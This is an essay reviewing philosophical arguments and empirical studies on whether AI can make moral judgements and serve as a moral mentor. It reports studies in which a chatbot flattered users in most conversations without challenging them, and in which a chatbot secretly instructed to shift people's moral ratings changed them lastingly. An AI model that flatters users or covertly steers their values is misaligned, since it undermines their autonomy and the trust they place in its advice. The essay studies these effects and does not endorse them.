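Volkman and Gabriels leave open the possibility that machines will eventually make moral judgements, and they offer some evidence for it. Go has a single winner and no negotiation, so they turn to Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and make promises that they sometimes break. In 2022 the technology company Meta presented Cicero, an AI agent with one part for conversation and another for planning moves, which played Diplomacy at a human level. Volkman and Gabriels write that, insofar as building coalitions resembles moral thinking, there is reason to expect that AI can eventually learn moral thinking.

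A good Diplomacy player has to work out what the other players want, which moral judgement also requires. But the aim of the game is to control more of the map, and a player may help an ally for ten turns only to attack at the best moment. The success of Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, showed that a machine can take account of other people's interests in its plans, but swindlers also do this, so the ability isn't enough for moral judgement.

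Several of Gabriels's other claims concern what AI could do when she made them, so they can go out of date. In 2021 she remarked that research on machine argument was in its infancy. In the 2023 paper, Volkman and Gabriels wrote that it is "extremely difficult" to teach AI to tell contexts apart reliably, and they doubted that near-term AI would be capable of nuanced judgement "beyond that of any clever adolescent".

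They took the adolescent from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who wrote in 1991 that a moral theory any clever adolescent could apply must be inadequate. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that a bright teenager can master geometry, but that practical wisdom, the skill of seeing what matters in a situation and judging well, takes experience.

The forecast was reasonable in March 2023. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* reports that researchers gave ChatGPT the Moral Competence Test 100 times between May and July of that year. The test measures whether people rate arguments by their moral quality, even arguments against their own opinion. The GPT-4 version averaged 29 out of 100 and the older GPT-3.5 version averaged 19, which the researchers classed as medium competence. Both versions' scores varied a good deal between attempts.

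Later results are much stronger. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them whether a person or GPT-4 had written each one. The raters judged GPT-4's better on almost every measure. But people can mistake fluent writing for wisdom, so a stricter test would compare a model's reasoning with a list of what it should contain.

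MoReBench, a 2025 set of 1,000 dilemmas, provides such lists. Philosophers wrote the criteria for each dilemma, and an automated judge checks whether a model's answer meets them. Leading models scored only about 60–75%. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had listed considerations while the models had written essays. When they asked models to write lists for 100 of the dilemmas, three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' considerations. In a further comparison, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one.

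Zhu and Lazar then examined the criteria and concluded that 44% were too specific under MoReBench's own instructions, which call for criteria that reflect what most good answers would include. After two language models rewrote these, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This rise is less convincing than the 44% finding, since looser criteria are easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B met slightly more of the rewritten criteria than Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Unless small models are excellent moral reasoners, the revised test is too easy to tell good answers from mediocre ones.

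These studies overturn most of what Gabriels said about machines' abilities. Machine argument is no longer in its infancy. Even the small model in the Google DeepMind experiment, before its training, picked the argument that people preferred in 78.5% of the pairs on which it gave a stable verdict. It gave no stable verdict on a third of all pairs. Her claim about context, as she originally made it, is also out of date. Today's chatbots can easily explain why killing in self-defence differs from killing for money, and the models in the refusal study seldom questioned a fair rule but often questioned an unfair one.

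Models are less reliable when a situation contains distractions. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which morally irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Moods sway people's judgements too, but machines were expected not to have this weakness.

The forecast about the clever adolescent has failed for written moral analysis and advice. In another study that Zhu and Lazar cite, from 2025, a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in how much moral expertise people saw in its answers, which few teenagers could do. But Hursthouse was making a different point, since a clever adolescent might do well at listing the considerations in a dilemma that somebody has already written up. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could succeed at this and still fail in messier settings, where it has to notice for itself what matters.

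### Knowing what is right and doing it

Developers now give models values in a way that fits neither of the two approaches Gabriels compared, hand-written rules and patterns in data. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including people's arguments about right and wrong. Then people or other models compare its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Many developers also describe in ordinary language how the model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude, and train the model to apply these principles to new cases. Unlike a decision tree, the principles leave room for context, but people still have to write them.

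Training can improve how a model's moral arguments sound more than it improves the model's judgement. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded their model for good arguments, it used "because" and "though" less often and "must" more often, but its verdicts got no better. A model can also reason about a moral question without acting on its reasoning. In the refusal study by Pattison and colleagues, models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 56.5% of their refusals to help people get around bad rules. They helped in 24.6% of cases with bad rules and 4.2% of cases with fair ones, so the difference between the rules had only a small effect on what they did.

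Philosophers disagree about whether such a gap shows that models do not judge at all. In a doctoral thesis entitled *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Joris Graff doubts that current AI systems can carefully weigh values, norms and interests, according to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*. Jen Semler is more open to the possibility. According to MINT's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, she thinks a moral agent must be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding, and she argues that none of these capacities requires consciousness. Her conditions are more demanding than Gabriels's sequence, because a machine could have good intuitions, argue well and start from a sound theory, yet not respond to moral reasons when it acts. The refusal study is relevant here because the models often discussed the reasons for breaking a rule and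 then did not act on them, though caution may explain some of those refusals.

### The lack of an agreed standard

Volkman and Gabriels called the clever-adolescent forecast "decisive" against letting machines replace human moral judgement. Their case would now be weak if it rested on that forecast alone, but they have another argument that does not depend on how capable the machines are. People can know that a machine gives the right answers only if they already know those answers, and in morality they often do not. A better machine would not solve this problem, because people would still have to take its superiority on faith.

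The argument proves too much when stated that strongly. Nobody could have found AlphaGo's famous move for it, but experts came to see that the move was good. People can likewise recognise a good moral argument they would not have thought of, as some of Haidt's subjects did. They can also spot a machine's clear errors without a complete theory of ethics. For example, a model that sides with whoever describes a quarrel is making an error, regardless of which party is right.

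These checks can't settle a question when well-informed people have heard the same arguments and still disagree, for instance about whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to protect the patient from himself. More training data would record the disagreement in greater detail without resolving it. The dispute over MoReBench arises for the same reason. Models scored about 71 on criteria written by philosophers, and 89 after language models revised the criteria. Deciding which score is more accurate requires deciding what a good moral analysis contains, which is itself a moral question. Zhu and Lazar, who are among the more optimistic researchers on machine moral reasoning, recommend that future tests allow for more than one reasonable way to work through a case.

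## AI as a mentor instead of an oracle

Volkman and Gabriels want AI to train people's moral judgement through conversation, because people who disagree about which moral answers are right cannot simply build a machine to supply them. They presented the idea at a conference in July 2021, under the title *On the Limits of Safe Moral Enhancement through AI Mentors*, and developed it in their 2023 paper.

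The paper belongs to a debate about using AI for moral enhancement, which means making people morally better. Volkman and Gabriels take two terms from the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. In exhaustive enhancement, the machine's judgement replaces the person's, so people improve by following its instructions. In auxiliary enhancement, the machine helps people make their own decisions.

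### Proposals for moral machines

The philosopher Eric Dietrich took the exhaustive idea furthest in 2001. He expects machines to become so much better than people morally that people should choose extinction and leave the planet to the machines, which he calls "homo sapiens 2.0".

Most proposals are auxiliary. In 2015, Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen suggested a system that would recommend actions based on how its user ranked values from a list, and warn her when she was too tired or hungry to think well. Three years later, Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu proposed the artificial moral advisor, an AI system that tells its user which action is morally best, given certain values. The user picks a version that matches her outlook, such as one set up by Catholic experts, and the advisor works out what a fully informed, impartial and consistent observer with that outlook would recommend.

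Michal Klincewicz objected that a user who starts with bad values would only become more consistently bad. He would build moral commitments into the system and have it present arguments for them, leaving the user free to disagree.

### The case against the oracle

Volkman and Gabriels compare the exhaustive machine to an oracle and see two problems with it, each of which makes the other worse. People have no agreed standard for checking the oracle's answers, so they need their own judgement to notice when it goes wrong. But judgement takes practice, and people who let a machine decide get less practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the resulting loss of judgement moral deskilling. A more competent machine increases the danger, because people will rely on it more.

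An oracle also makes moral disengagement easier. The psychologist Albert Bandura uses this term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards, as when a chief executive treats a decision to close a factory as purely economic. Someone using an oracle could similarly excuse a decision by saying that the system recommended it. Volkman and Gabriels add that since the Nuremberg trials people have widely agreed that nobody should just follow another person's orders. They see no reason to be more comfortable with following a machine's orders.

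The best evidence for deskilling comes from outside ethics. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) cites research showing that habitual use of satellite navigation harms spatial memory. It argues that the same loss would be worse in ethics, because moral skill is valuable in itself and not just useful for getting somewhere, as map-reading is. The comparison makes moral deskilling plausible but doesn't show that it happens. Most people practise moral judgement every day, in quarrels and gossip as well as at work, so they would have to hand over a great deal of it to machines before they ran short of practice. A hospital ethics committee is more at risk, because a machine could take over most of the cases the committee learns from.

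A defender of the oracle could reply that good conduct matters more than skill. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024) imagine two flawed women who want to be better. Alison works on her character for years, while Beth takes a pill that brings her to the same point at once. Alison's improvement may deserve more praise, but Gordon and colleagues ask how many people should suffer mistreatment while she works on it. The question is fair, but it supports using an oracle only if the oracle works. The story assumes that Beth's pill works, and we can't assume the same of a real machine.

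### The dilemma for assistants

Volkman and Gabriels argue that auxiliary systems, which seem to avoid these problems by leaving the final decision to the user, face a dilemma. If the system takes the user's values as given, it respects the variety of moral views but improves her only a little, by making her better informed and more consistent. If it steers her towards better values, that assumes its designers know which values are better. A user who does not share those values must either obey the system, which would make it an oracle again, or carry on as before.

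They think Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor faces this dilemma too. Its ideal observer is meant to be fairly neutral between moral outlooks, but the theory behind it is one of many accounts of morality, and not a popular one.

The second half of the dilemma leaves out the possibility that a user who disagrees with the system will listen to its reasons and change her mind, rather than simply obey or carry on as before. Klincewicz's proposal relies on this possibility, as do the mentors that Volkman and Gabriels go on to recommend. Their dilemma is therefore a weaker objection to systems that give reasons than to systems that only deliver verdicts.

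Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish deference from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she defers to his authority. If he points at the window and she looks, he inspires her to learn the same fact without depending on him for it. Deference is often sensible about history or physics, but they give three reasons against it in ethics. Someone who knows that an act is wrong but not why will struggle with new cases, leaves the work of moral thinking to the rest of her community, and gets no practice in it herself. They conclude that designers should build "inspiration machines", whose output users treat as something to think about. The user's attitude matters more than the wording, since she can treat even a pointed question as an order.

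### A neutral Socrates

Lara and Deckers tried to avoid steering the user by making their assistant neutral. It asks questions, as Socrates did, and gives no verdict. It checks whether the user's factual claims are true, her terms clear and her arguments valid, and explains what the main ethical theories imply about the issue. Once she has decided, it can help her carry out her decision.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, defends this neutrality as a protection for the user's autonomy. He argues that a user's values are her own only if she has reflected on them and come to identify with them, which she cannot do if a designer has quietly guided her to them. He would even avoid giving the assistant a human appearance or simulated emotions, because users might become attached to it. He also rejects the objection that such training would produce only a clever debater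 who can defend anything, because many moral views depend on false factual claims or contradict their holder's other beliefs, and so would fail the assistant's tests. Lara accepts that several incompatible views would pass.

Volkman and Gabriels agree with the aim of training the user but find the assistant too bland. The real Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian", and people learned by arguing with someone who had a point of view. Volkman and Gabriels compare ethics to science, where researchers each favour their own hypotheses and the community exposes their biases.

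Lara's assistant is also less neutral than he suggests. He says that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that considers everyone's interests equally. Many philosophers accept this, but the assistant would argue from the start against someone who thinks that family comes first and that this needs no impersonal justification. If an assistant can't avoid having a point of view, Volkman and Gabriels's preference for stating it openly seems reasonable.

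### Many mentors

Volkman and Gabriels propose a set of AI mentors, each a conversational AI that speaks from one wisdom tradition. One might speak as the Stoic Epictetus and another as Confucius, and a single tradition could have several competing mentors. The mentors would argue with the user and with one another. Volkman and Gabriels picture the transcript as a book that keeps growing, with the user as co-author and "ultimate publisher and editor". The whole collection would be like a library whose variety makes it balanced, although no book in it is neutral.

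Developers could build the mentors one at a time. Volkman and Gabriels point to a version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that researchers trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook its sentences for his. Current models are far more capable, so building a mentor that convincingly imitates Epictetus is no longer the main difficulty.

Volkman and Gabriels insist that the AI mentors are tools and are no more real mentors than a "Facebook friend" is a real friend. They think a program can teach ethics without being a moral agent, as a book can.

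An invented case shows how the four kinds of system differ. A nurse discovers at the end of a night shift that a colleague gave a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller. A doctor has since examined the patient and found him well. The colleague, who is a friend, begs her not to report the mistake.

- **An oracle** tells her to report it. It may add reasons, but she does not need to understand them in order to obey.
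- **A tailored advisor** consults the ranking she gave it months ago. If she put loyalty first, it recommends a private talk with her friend, and if she put patient safety first, it recommends a report. It does not ask whether she still accepts the ranking.
- **A neutral Socratic assistant** asks whether she would stay silent for a colleague she disliked, and what she means by "no harm done". It might point out that she has been awake for twenty hours. It takes no position on what friends owe each other.
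- **A set of mentors** disagrees in front of her. The Stoic asks whether she is protecting her friend or avoiding an unpleasant conversation. The Confucian argues that a loyal friend would urge him to report himself first. A utilitarian, concerned with the best overall consequences, replies that the ward needs the report soon, to find out why the mistake happened.

The mentors give the nurse the most to think about, but they also take the longest. If nobody had examined the patient yet, she would need to call a doctor at once, and a simple instruction would help her more than a debate. Mentors are therefore more useful for practising before such a night, or for thinking it over afterwards.

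### Trust in medicine

In their 2021 response to Gabriels's advisory report, Frank and Klincewicz pointed out that a nurse or doctor who uses moral advice from AI also has to answer to patients. Patients usually cannot check a medical decision, so they rely on the doctor to act in their interest, and their trust depends on how the whole profession has behaved in the past. If the doctor follows a system that she cannot explain, the patient has to rely on her trust in it. Frank and Klincewicz compare her to a salesman whose excellent products make customers trust the brand without making them trust salesmen. It is also unclear who should answer for the system's mistakes, because engineers and companies do not have a doctor's duties to the patient.

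They expect this to erode trust in medicine "inevitably", but they recommend extra training for doctors to counteract it, which would make little sense if the erosion were certain. Their objection applies most strongly to oracles and tailored advisors. A nurse who has argued a case through with several mentors can give the patient her own reasons and take responsibility for them, if she did the thinking herself.

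### What counts as getting better

Volkman and Gabriels would judge a user of AI mentors as teachers judge a philosophy student, by the "clarity, cogency, profundity, and sensitivity" of her contributions to a discussion. They could do this without knowing the right answers, but they would be assessing how well she discusses morality, and an articulate person can still behave badly. For Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, an intervention improves someone morally only if it strengthens her motivation to do right. The nurse might speak with great sensitivity about her duty to patients and still keep quiet to save a friendship. Lara concedes that his assistant would affect motivation only indirectly, through good arguments.

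Supporters of exhaustive enhancement might find the proposal too modest, since it gives people interactive books but leaves all their human limitations in place. Volkman and Gabriels answer with an argument from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers to make Odysseus a god. Nussbaum thinks this would give him a different life with different aims, which would not clearly be a better life *for him*. Wanting to leave the human condition behind like this is external transcendence. AI mentors are meant to help with internal transcendence, which means overcoming particular faults while remaining human.

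This is a good reply to Dietrich, whose improved beings are no longer people. It is a weaker argument against an ordinary oracle, because someone who asks a machine whether to report a colleague does not become another kind of being by following its advice. Against such an oracle, Volkman and Gabriels have to rely on their arguments about checking and practice.

They admit that having many competing mentors could make moral improvement harder, but they welcome this because the effort develops the skill. Lara, however, expects that only people who already believe in examining their lives will put up with so much questioning, so the people who most need a mentor may be the least likely to use one.

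### Choosing among the mentors

A user also has to decide which mentors to consult and believe, which seems to require the judgement that the mentors are supposed to teach. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people trusted an AI's moral verdict more, and were more willing to act on it, when it matched what they already believed. Someone who values toughness may therefore pick the sternest Stoic and never hear about compassion.

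The proposal can still work despite this problem, because people learn other skills without first being experts. A beginner at the piano cannot tell a great teacher from a good one, but she can usually recognise a bad one, and her judgement improves as she learns. Debate between the mentors also helps, because the user hears objections she did not ask for. This requires the system to bring in an opponent by default. As Volkman and Gabriels describe it, though, the user stays in charge and could presumably remove any mentor she found annoying.

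Someone also has to decide which traditions to include. A developer who offers Confucius but leaves out a defender of slavery has made a moral judgement for the user, and probably a good one. So the dilemma about steering applies to the mentors too, though less severely, because offering ten mentors steers people less than offering one. Commercial pressure may be a bigger problem. Judging by Gabriels's own account of distraction by design, a company that earns more the longer people use its product would prefer mentors who are pleasant to talk to.

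Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, thinks that AI advisers tend to remove the resistance that critical judgement needs in order to develop. A good friend or teacher sometimes disapproves of our ideas, whereas a chatbot may mostly affirm them. AI mentors that disagree with the user would supply some of this resistance. But Richter also locates moral competence in social practices, where people demand reasons from one another. An AI mentor is a weak substitute for these practices, because the nurse can close the program when she tires of the Confucian mentor, whereas she has to keep working with her colleague.

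### How AI advice affects people

Volkman and Gabriels call it "an empirical matter" whether talking to such a system would improve anyone. Later experiments have mostly tested ordinary chatbots, and their results give reason to take the worry about deference seriously.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in Britain everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle at the promised price after a stranger offers more. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed that a philosopher had written it. They trusted the philosopher more, but the advice influenced them equally under either label. In a second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot for help with their own problems. It gave half of them absurd answers, such as recommending daily interpretive dance for a team that was not sharing the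 work. It then advised everyone on a dilemma they had already judged. Their answers shifted by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the earlier absurd answers made no difference. Since everyone received advice, some of that shift may come from people answering differently the second time.

In the third experiment, the most relevant to AI mentors, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have put people off. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five. If people pay little attention to the reasons, they could still treat a mentor that argues well as an authority.

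Ordinary chatbots also seldom argue with the user. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants they might win £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The chatbot affirmed what the user wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. People rated it more trustworthy than the human advisers. The three groups' final donations did not differ significantly.

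The same experiment shows how easily a chatbot's position shifts. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. A virtual Epictetus that adapted to its users in this way would soon stop giving Stoic advice.

Developers can instruct a chatbot to maintain a moral position, but this creates a different danger, because the chatbot may then change users' moral views without their noticing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed it to push their ratings up or down.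 When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, with only 26 people in the analysis, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests, but does not prove, that they did not notice its influence. AI mentors that state which moral tradition they follow would at least make their aims visible.

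Having several mentors may also limit the influence of each. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, advice from a robot shifted people's choices for a while, but they often returned towards their first preference after hearing a different recommendation. People can also take an opposing argument seriously. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that 32% of participants reversed their judgement about diverting a runaway trolley, and 37% about pushing someone in front of it, after an AI argued against them. The reversals show that these participants were willing to change their minds, but not that their thinking had improved.

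One experiment did measure the quality of people's reasoning. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral questions with or without an AI teammate, and speakers were scored on how well they backed up their claims with reasons or qualifications. Groups with a supportive AI scored 0.86, compared with 0.76 for groups without AI. Groups with a contrarian AI scored 0.77, which is no real difference from having no AI. These results are encouraging for Volkman and Gabriels's general idea but less so for their emphasis on debate. They suggest that a mentor should help users build their own case before attacking it.

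These scores come from discussions in which the AI was still taking part. To test the proposal, researchers would need to let people practise with several mentors for some months and then see how they discuss and act on unfamiliar dilemmas without help. A comparison group should read the same philosophers on paper, because Volkman and Gabriels expect AI mentors to do better than books.
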